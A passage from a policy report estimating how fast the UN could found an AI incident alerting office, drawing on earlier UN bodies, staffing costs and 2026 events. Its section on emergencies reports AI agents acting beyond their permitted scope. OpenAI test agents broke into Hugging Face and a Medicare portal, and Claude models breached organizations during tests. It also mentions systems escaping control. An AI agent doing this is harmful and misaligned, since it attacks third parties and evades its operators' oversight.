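Having a text ready helped in several of the same cases. The nuclear experts adapted guidelines from the previous year, and the Assembly copied much of UNEP's founding resolution from the Stockholm conference. In the Global Digital Compact, governments had already said that the digital office should build on the envoy's office.

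UN Women is the clearest example of a detailed proposal that did not lead to quick agreement. Its founding panel proposed a structure, a rank for its head and a board in 2006, but governments still argued for 44 months. Similarly, guidelines on emergency help after nuclear accidents did not lead to a treaty until Chernobyl. Having a draft saves only the time needed to write it, which was rarely the longest part of the process.

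### Rich sponsors and willing coalitions

Backing from a national government helped IRENA and probably WAICO. The idea behind IRENA made no progress for 26 years before Germany began to promote it, and China supported WAICO by offering training and a headquarters.

But wealthy supporters can be a liability, because their eagerness gives others something to bargain with, as happened with UN Women. The nuclear convention took the least time to agree and apparently needed no large donor.

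A sponsor's money seems to matter more after the founding, as it did when the United Arab Emirates covered much of IRENA's shortfall.

WAICO and IRENA were also the two bodies that coalitions of willing states founded without seeking general consent. Agreement took 12 months for WAICO and 24 for IRENA, compared with a median of 14 for the five UN bodies, so coalitions were not clearly faster. Ratification then took another 17 months for IRENA. The main advantage of a coalition is a better chance of reaching any agreement at all.

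### Asking for little

None of the seven bodies can give orders to governments, and most cannot give orders to other UN agencies either. A weak mandate does not by itself explain why UNEP, the digital office and WAICO were agreed quickly, because UN Women and the AI Panel also have weak mandates and took longer.

Comparing a weak and a strong proposal on the same subject is more informative, and suggests that asking for less makes agreement easier. Governments agreed on UNEP, a small coordinating programme, in nine months, but later failed to agree on a stronger environment organization in 111 months. They deadlocked in the UN over renewable energy targets in 2007, and less than two years later 75 of them signed a treaty creating a renewable energy agency without targets. Other circumstances also changed between the two proposals in each pair.

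The nuclear convention is the exception, because it contains a legal duty and took only four months. Even there, governments left out nuclear weapons.

### Disasters

The two warning systems had the quickest agreements in the table, and both followed a disaster. But agreement on UNEP, the digital office and WAICO also came within a year, without a disaster.

UNAIDS is hard to explain, since it took 31 months to open in the middle of an epidemic. The reason may be that the harm built up slowly and WHO was already running a service. If so, a disaster should speed governments up most when it is sudden and nobody is already in charge.

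### Four more bodies

Four bodies outside the table give a rough check on these patterns. They are well-known cases, not a random sample.

The Secretary-General suggested creating the **UN Office of Counter-Terrorism** to the General Assembly on 22 February 2017 (United Nations, 2017), and the Assembly approved it by consensus on 15 June. Its head was appointed six days later (PeaceWomen, *UN Office of Counterterrorism*). The office took over two units from the UN's political department, with their staff and donors, and the Secretary-General asked for only two new posts.

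**The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response.** The Secretary-General wrote to the Assembly on 17 September 2014, and the Assembly backed him unanimously two days later. He established the mission the same day and ordered advance teams to reach West Africa by 22 September, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Establishment of Ebola Emergency Response Mission* (2014). The mission reached full capacity in January 2015 and closed that July.

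Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for **the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria** in April 2001, and its board first met in January 2002, according to the fund's *Annual Report 2002/2003* (2003). The fund made its first payment in December 2002, 20 months after Annan's speech.

President Eisenhower proposed the **International Atomic Energy Agency** on 8 December 1953. Seventy states signed its founding treaty on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957), and the treaty entered into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, 2016).

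The Counter-Terrorism Office fits the pattern closely. It had existing staff, and the Assembly had set a deadline of May 2017 for suggestions. One of the office's two units had already raised $132 million, including $110 million from Saudi Arabia. The Secretary-General promised governments that the office would have no power to monitor or supervise them.

The Ebola mission shows how little the UN General Assembly has to write in an emergency. In *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014), the Assembly welcomed the Secretary-General's "intention" to establish the mission, asked him to do so promptly and left a detailed report for later. The mission could also take vehicles and equipment from UN peacekeeping. Hiring was slower. Lupel and Snyder (2017), in *The Mission to Stop Ebola*, found that the UN's staff rosters lacked specialists such as epidemiologists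 and that its rules did not let it bring them in temporarily at short notice. The mission had 211 international staff by the end of December.

The two-day figure is misleading, however, because it counts only from the Secretary-General's request. The outbreak had begun in December 2013, and the decision came almost six months after the first case was reported to WHO, as WHO (2014) acknowledged. Cases rose from 528 in mid-June to 5,335 in mid-September, while WHO led the response and UN agencies disagreed about whether this was a health crisis or something wider. As with AIDS, having an organization already in charge seems to have delayed the decision to try something else, even though this disaster moved much faster.

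The Global Fund is the most useful comparison, because it dealt with the same epidemic as UNAIDS but opened nine months after Annan's call, while UNAIDS opened 31 months after it was proposed. The Fund had several advantages. Donors had pledged more than $1.5 billion by July 2001, before it existed. The founders registered it as a Swiss foundation, so they did not need a treaty or a UN resolution. They also relied on other organisations for almost everything, including about 20 staff on loan, a trustee from the World Bank and administrative services from WHO. Above all, the Fund added money to what others were doing and did not replace anyone's programme. Its start could also be counted from a G8 summit in July 2000, where leaders agreed that existing institutions could not channel enough money, which would double the time to 18 months.

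States took almost 35 months to agree on the IAEA, even though it had the most powerful sponsor of all. Its founders were asking for much more than the founders of any body in the table.

### What speed costs

The founders of fast bodies usually saved time by postponing something. The digital office opened without the ten extra posts the Secretary-General wanted, and WAICO's founders signed before working out how to run it. The Global Fund's director admitted that the fund had approved its first grants without a system for paying them. By the end of July 2003, it had committed $1.5 billion and paid out $74 million.

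The Ebola mission postponed consultation. Its first leaders gave orders from a headquarters in Ghana, outside the affected countries, with little input from local groups or many of the charities already treating patients. Lupel and Snyder think this may have helped the mission grow quickly, but it caused so much resentment that the UN changed the mission's structure in January.

Among the seven bodies in the table, UNEP and the digital office had the shortest agreement times and the longest build-ups. This pattern would make sense if founders agree quickly by leaving difficult questions for later. But the evidence is fragile, because the digital office's 13 months is an upper limit, and UN Women, which took the longest to agree, would also have a long build-up if it were counted as working only once its merger was complete.

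A strong mandate does not guarantee a strong body either. The IAEA's founders gave it the job of checking that countries did not use the material it supplied for military purposes. But in 1957 and for several years afterwards, it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", according to Fischer, a former senior IAEA official. Its board did not approve a system of checks until 31 January 1961, more than seven years after Eisenhower's speech, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961).

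Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organizations since 1950 by whether they still met and made progress towards their goals. About 52 per cent were alive, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and the remaining 38 per cent or so were "zombies", which kept their offices open but achieved little. Most economic organizations try to lower trade barriers, so the share of zombies may be quite different among warning services. Still, a planner who counts every opening as a success could be wrong almost half the time.

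Gray attributes the difference mainly to whether an organization can attract good staff and let them act on their own. This complicates the advice to borrow people from an existing body. Borrowing saves months at the start, but the new body could perform poorly for years if the host sends its weaker staff or insists on approving everything they do.

Involving existing staff in the design may make a new body more independent. Johnson reports in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* (Duck of Minerva) that organizations designed this way are less likely to give governments vetoes and other formal means of control. A government that wants tight control therefore has reason to object, and its objections could use up some of the time saved.

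### Reasons to distrust the pattern

Some subjects may be easy, and governments may create bodies for them that are both fast and weak. In that case, weakening the mandate on a hard subject would not speed things up much. Comparing bodies on the same subject partly addresses this. Asking for less helped on the environment and on renewable energy, but on AIDS the Global Fund was faster than UNAIDS even though it handled far more money. A proper test would require proposing a strong and a weak body on the same subject at the same time, and nobody has tried that.

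Sponsors also choose when to start. Germany began recruiting for IRENA when Social Democrats ran the three relevant ministries. The Secretary-General proposed the Counter-Terrorism Office after the Assembly had asked him for ideas. Agreement time therefore often starts when the chances are already good, and a sponsor who has to start at a less favorable time should expect to take longer.

The most serious problem is probably that the cases leave out failures. Studying only successes makes the seven causes seem more important than they are. France's proposal for a UN Environment Organization failed even though it had an existing body to convert, a major summit as a deadline and 46 supporting countries. It would have looked promising on a checklist of these causes.

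Even a successfully founded body may not last. More than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer exist, according to *Death of international organizations*.

### What a planner can control

The choice of host is the decision planners most clearly control, and it has the best evidence behind it, at least for set-up time. The host should have people already doing similar work, and the plan should disturb them as little as possible. Joint hosting by several agencies is riskier because each can delay the founding agreement.

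A planner can also write the text in advance and decide how much to ask for. Governments accept a small request more easily, but leaving out some things would keep the new body from doing its job. The Global Fund could manage for a few months without a payment system because its applicants were still negotiating their grants. A warning service needs night staff from the day it opens, because it has to be able to send warnings at any hour.

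Planners can only partly control deadlines. They can aim for a conference or the December budget session, but a government that loses nothing by waiting will not act because of the date. Finding a sponsor depends even more on luck. Planners can look for an interested government and make its task easier, but they cannot arrange for a friendly party to win an election. Building a coalition depends on luck in much the same way, and is worth considering mainly when a few opponents would block consensus and the body could work without them.

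People can decide in advance what will be ready when a disaster happens. The IAEA already had guidelines when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, but the Pacific tsunami centre had no list of officials to call in Indian Ocean countries when the 2004 tsunami struck. Making such a list does not require a treaty, a sponsor or a General Assembly vote.

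## A realistic timeline for a UN AI alerting office

Suppose a government or the Secretary-General formally proposes an AI alerting office on 1 January 2027. A small unit inside an existing UN office could plausibly open that November and start answering calls at night in October 2028. An office created by the General Assembly would probably start answering calls at night in late 2029, and a treaty body in 2031. Governments would have no legal duty to report AI emergencies until about mid-2030, whichever office they chose, unless a disaster made them act faster.

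These dates are original estimates based on the nine earlier cases, and no UN body has adopted them as a plan.

### The position in December 2026

On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, co-hosted by the UN and Barbados. He asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The UN's news service reported a weaker request, to "begin discussions" on a framework, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Governments could easily begin talks within a year, but to finish them in that time they would need five months less than the negotiations on the UN's AI Panel took.

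Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is the closest his call comes to alerting, but studying an incident afterwards differs from warning people while it is happening. Press reports of the summit mention no alerting office, and it is unconfirmed whether any government has formally proposed one. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a small AI office in the Secretariat to support the UN's other AI work, but the proposed office included no emergency service.

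Guterres leaves office on 31 December. By early December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor, and some diplomats thought a senior UN official might have to act as caretaker, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. This uncertainty matters most for the quickest option, a unit the Secretary-General could start without a vote, because a caretaker would probably be reluctant to start anything new. Guterres has said he will advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, but the successor doesn't have to follow that advice.

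The UN is also short of money. Guterres has proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2 per cent less than in 2026, which would abolish some senior posts and downgrade 14 others, Global Issues reported. The Secretariat has already lost 3,116 regular-budget posts under his UN80 reforms.

In these conditions, a new body can face proposed cuts soon after it is created, as the Afghanistan investigation mechanism did. The UN Human Rights Council created it by consensus in October 2025 to collect evidence of international crimes. About a year later, the UN's budget advisers, ACABQ, recommended cutting 7 of its 17 posts for 2027, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Committee Proposes Drastic Cuts to Afghanistan Investigations* (2026). Governments had already scaled down the original plan because of the cash crisis. Human Rights Watch campaigned for the mechanism and wants the Assembly to reject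 the cuts, as the Assembly has done with similar advice before.

### Two new arrangements outside the Assembly

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the two governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the two countries as establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

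Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. It is unconfirmed whether the channel can carry a message yet. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an "incident" and who would sit at each end. Both questions also apply to a UN office.

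The other arrangement is a centre on AI, peace and security at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News that the institute set up the centre in the summer of 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The centre runs a forum on military AI and is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry, but it does not issue warnings.

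The United States contributed only months after voting against the members of the UN's AI Panel. It may be more willing to pay for a small project in an existing institute than to accept a new body in which every government has a say. UNIDIR also works on a subject that the AI Panel is not allowed to cover. Still, paying for research commits a government to much less than promising to report its own accidents would.

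### Three schedules

The first schedule is for a unit funded by voluntary contributions within an existing office, such as the UN's digital technologies office. The second is for an office that the General Assembly creates and funds from the regular budget. The third is for a treaty body. All three start on 1 January 2027, and the figures for each stage come from the earlier cases.

| Route | Estimate | Agreement + set-up + build-up (months) | Opens | Can warn at night | States must report |
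|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an existing office | Low | 4 + 0.3 + 3.5 | May 2027 | August 2027 | No duty |
| | Central | 9 + 1 + 11 | November 2027 | October 2028 | No duty |
| | High | 17 + 5.5 + 25 | November 2028 | December 2030 | No duty |
| Assembly office | Low | 9 + 0.5 + 3.5 | October 2027 | February 2028 | No duty |
| | Central | 17 + 5.5 + 11 | November 2028 | October 2029 | No duty |
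| | High | 44 + 17 + 25 | February 2032 | March 2034 | No duty |
| Treaty body | Low | 12 + 4 + 3.5 | May 2028 | August 2028 | May 2028 |
| | Central | 24 + 17 + 11 | June 2030 | May 2031 | June 2030 |
| | High | 44 + 17 + 25 | February 2032 | March 2034 | February 2032 |

In the central case, for example, agreeing on the unit takes nine months and setting it up takes one, so it opens on 1 November 2027. Building it up takes another eleven months, so night cover starts on 1 October 2028.

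The values come from these cases:

- For the unit, agreement takes as long as it did for the nuclear accident convention, the digital office or the AI Panel. Set-up takes as long as for the digital office, the Indian Ocean tsunami system or the AI Panel.
- For the Assembly office, agreement follows UNEP, the AI Panel or UN Women, and set-up follows UNEP, the AI Panel or UNAIDS.
- For the treaty body, agreement follows WAICO, IRENA or UN Women. UN Women had no treaty, but it took the longest of all the cases to agree, and a duty to report AI incidents could be just as contentious. Set-up follows WAICO for the low value and IRENA for the other two.
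- Build-up is the same for all three routes, because a night shift takes about as long to hire and train whatever the office's legal form. It follows UNAIDS, the initial tsunami system or UNEP.

The central totals look reasonable next to the record. The unit would take 21 months, and the digital office took at most 22. The Assembly office would take 33.5 months, compared with a median of 35 for the seven bodies. The treaty body would take 52 months, one more than IRENA took.

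The earliest dates are much less likely, because an office would have to be lucky at every stage and none of the earlier cases was. The four months for the unit also come from negotiations held just after Chernobyl, and WAICO's four months of set-up are a minimum because it had not finished. The process could also run past the latest dates. If night cover took as long as the IAEA's 24-hour warning point, even a unit that opened in November 2027 would not have it until 2041. That seems too pessimistic, because the IAEA presumably had someone on call before it set up the warning point.

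The budget calendar would delay the Assembly office a little. Regular-budget posts normally start on 1 January, so in the central case the office would open in January 2029 and add night cover in December 2029.

### What a night shift costs

A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,700 of them after weekends, leave and training, so staffing one post around the clock takes five or six people. Keeping two people on duty, so that one can check a report while the other answers the telephone, would take 10 or 11.

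The digital office has six permanent posts, barely enough people to staff one chair even if they did nothing else. The Assembly gave that office $1.54 million for its first year. At the same cost per post, 11 people would need about $2.8 million a year, twice what donors used to give the technology envoy's office. That is a small sum for a rich government, but someone would have to provide it every year.

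An Assembly office would have to win approval for these posts from a committee that is cutting others. If it asked for 12 posts and lost the same share that ACABQ proposed cutting from the Afghanistan mechanism, it would have seven left. Seven people could keep one position staffed around the clock and do very little else. A cut that would only slow an investigation could therefore leave a warning service unable to check reports at night.

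### When states would have to report

Neither a unit nor an Assembly office could require governments to report anything. The Assembly can bind members on the UN's budget, but a resolution asking them to report AI emergencies would only be a recommendation. The Security Council could require every state to report them, though any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.

That leaves a treaty, which governments can negotiate without founding a treaty body. The nuclear accident convention gave an existing agency the job of passing on reports. If governments began work on a similar AI convention in January 2027, and agreement and ratification took as long as they did for IRENA, the duty to report would begin in June 2030. The date would be the same whether reports went to a unit, an Assembly office or a new organization.

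Even then the duty would bind only the states that ratified. On the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He might distinguish a duty to report from a duty to regulate, as the nuclear convention does. But a planner should not expect the United States, which has the most leading AI companies, to be bound by June 2030, and no earlier case offers a sensible estimate of when it would be.

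### "Before AI emergencies arrive"

On a broad reading of the term, AI emergencies have already begun, so it is too late for the UN to build an alerting office "before AI emergencies arrive", as its supporters sometimes urge. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The attack could have caused serious harm across borders, although how close it came to doing so is debatable.

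Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public notice of the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Even a UN office staffed around the clock that month could hardly have named the source before the attack was over.

Other delays have been longer. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. In one case in June, agents got into a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance programme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations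 during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

An office that could pass on a warning in ten minutes would not have helped much in these cases, because the information took days or months to reach anyone outside the company. Staffing the office at night is worth paying for only if reports also arrive at night.

The phrase makes more sense if it means larger emergencies, which nobody has seen yet. Forecasts of when AI systems will be capable of causing them differ by decades:

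- OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026.
- Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected the first general AI system in October 2032, according to its list of questions in July 2026.
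- The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put general AI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost every mainly non-physical job, which is a much higher bar than automating AI research. The people with the shortest timelines work for AI companies and may gain from sounding confident. But the institute thinks its median expert has been underestimating recent progress, so the late date is somewhat doubtful too.

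If OpenAI meets its target, only the unit and the Assembly office could have night cover in time, and only if setting them up takes no longer than the low estimates. Once the budget calendar is included, the Assembly office would miss the target by a few weeks even on its low estimate. Even the slowest schedule would finish 16 years before the institute's date.

The slow forecasts are less reassuring than they sound, because an AI emergency does not require general AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were well short of it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told members of parliament that the national cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, expects many hacking incidents in 2027 and thinks some could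 involve AI worms that copy themselves. Both warnings appear in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

A planner who doesn't know when general AI will arrive can instead guess the yearly chance of a serious emergency. If that chance is 10 per cent, then in the central case the chance of at least one emergency is 17 per cent before the unit has night cover, 25 per cent before the Assembly office does and 37 per cent before the treaty body does. At 30 per cent a year, the figures rise to 46 per cent for the unit and 79 per cent for the treaty body. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, but the unit has a clear advantage at either rate, as long as it can get useful information without a legal duty to report.

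### Is the UN too slow?

The record supports this objection for anything that needs a long negotiation. AI systems change a great deal in four months, and in the central case a treaty body would not have staff answering calls at night until more than four years after the proposal.

The objection is weaker against a small unit, and the alternatives are not obviously faster. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that would require developers to report incidents. The earliest that could happen is the leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027, the same month the UN unit would open in the central case. Somebody would then still have to build a service to carry out the agreement.

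In the Indian Ocean, interim tsunami warnings began about three months after the disaster because existing centres sent them. The UN digital office has no overnight staff, so it could not start that quickly on its own. Whether the UN is too slow depends mainly on whether it tries to build a new service or uses an existing one.

### Should a smaller group go first?

There is a good case for letting the United States and China start. Most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries, and Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, dpa-AFX reported. The two governments can also share sensitive details with each other that neither would send to all 193 UN member states.

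The two governments also have a reason to hurry. If AI agents from one country got into the other's power grid, the country affected might mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, pointed out that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other.

But a channel built to prevent a war between two countries will not necessarily warn a third. The same runaway system could target Kenya or Peru, and they could hear nothing about it. Neither the American nor the Chinese announcement promised to tell other countries. Poorer countries would also be the least able to cope alone. Mediafax reported that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that high-income countries have around 500 teams that can respond to such incidents, while low-income countries have six.

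Another possibility is a coalition that includes companies. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, which would put more pressure on them than a UN resolution could.

So a smaller group should probably go first, as long as somebody passes on its warnings. The two governments could agree to send the UN a copy of any alert that concerns other countries, with the secret details removed. The UN unit would be little more than a mailing list at first, but that is what the Pacific tsunami centre lacked in 2004.

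### Would companies report?

The most serious objection comes from an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, which argues that each government has to find out what is happening inside its own companies before it can use the US–China channel.

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. It does not require them to notify a regulator, and it sets no deadline. Trump's new task force on the subject is working on ways to report incidents, but it has no power to regulate.

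China's government has much more power over its companies but has divided the work among several agencies. Many of the people with the best technical knowledge work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs.

Some American states have gone further. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to tell an authority if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days would have been a great improvement on the Medicare case, but is far too slow for an emergency that unfolds within hours. California also has no duty to tell the UN.

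Victims can report too, which partly answers the objection. Hugging Face spoke up before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and national cyber security centres already collect reports from organizations under attack. A UN unit could start with reports from those centres and wait for laws on developers. But a victim sees the damage before the cause. The British government treated a cyberattack on its Department for Work and Pensions in the autumn of 2026 as AI-enabled because of its speed, but had not established who was responsible.

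An office that relied on victims would therefore send out many warnings like "a fast, automated attack is under way, source unknown". These could still help other countries protect themselves. But they would not help with a system that had escaped its controls and had not yet attacked anyone, or with one that was helping someone make a biological weapon, so the office would need information from the company in those cases.

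### What would shorten each schedule

Build-up is the unit's longest stage, and using an existing night desk would shorten it most. The UN Secretariat already has a crisis centre in New York that works around the clock, mainly on security and humanitarian emergencies. Its staff could take a call, fill in a form and wake an AI specialist. If that cut build-up from 11 months to the low value of 3.5, the unit could warn governments at night from mid-February 2028 instead of October. It would still need specialists who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm when woken at night.

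In early 2027, before the unit has any money, the new Secretary-General could also ask every government to name a contact. The United States or China could use the list even if the unit never opened. Many poor countries have no specialist team to list, so their contact may have to be whoever can reach the telecoms regulator, the central bank and the power company at night.

Donors could shorten the agreement stage by pledging about three years of funding at the start. That would fund the unit through its central build-up and leave time to ask the Assembly for permanent posts. UNIDIR's five funders are the obvious governments to approach. Money from all five would make it harder to dismiss a warning as one side's propaganda, although any of them might expect a say over warnings about its own companies.

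Sponsors of an Assembly office should keep the proposal out of any wider AI package and attach a cost estimate from the start. They should aim to pass the resolution by September so that it reaches the December budget session. Converting a unit that already works would also help. If the unit keeps to its central schedule, it will have night cover a year before a separate Assembly office would, so governments would lose no protection by starting with the unit and negotiating afterwards.

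The best way to speed up a treaty is to require few states for it to enter into force. If three states were enough and governments could accept the treaty by signing it, as with the nuclear convention, set-up could take one month instead of 17. The duty to report would then begin in February 2029 in the central case. The first three states might have no significant AI companies, so the early date would matter only if larger countries joined soon afterwards or promised to follow the treaty before joining.

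Experts could write most of the text now, including a reporting form, a severity scale and a version of the Swiss trigger, tied to governments' own emergency plans. They could discuss a draft at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and offer the reporting rules to the G20 for its meeting in Manchester that November. If a disaster then made governments want a treaty, they might finish it in four months and be bound by it a month later, as happened in 1986. Without a draft, they would have to create a severity scale during the crisis.

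The unit should hold its first unannounced night drill within weeks of opening. Staff would send a test message to every contact and count how many replied within an hour. The first result would probably be poor, but governments could fix wrong numbers and unanswered phones in days.
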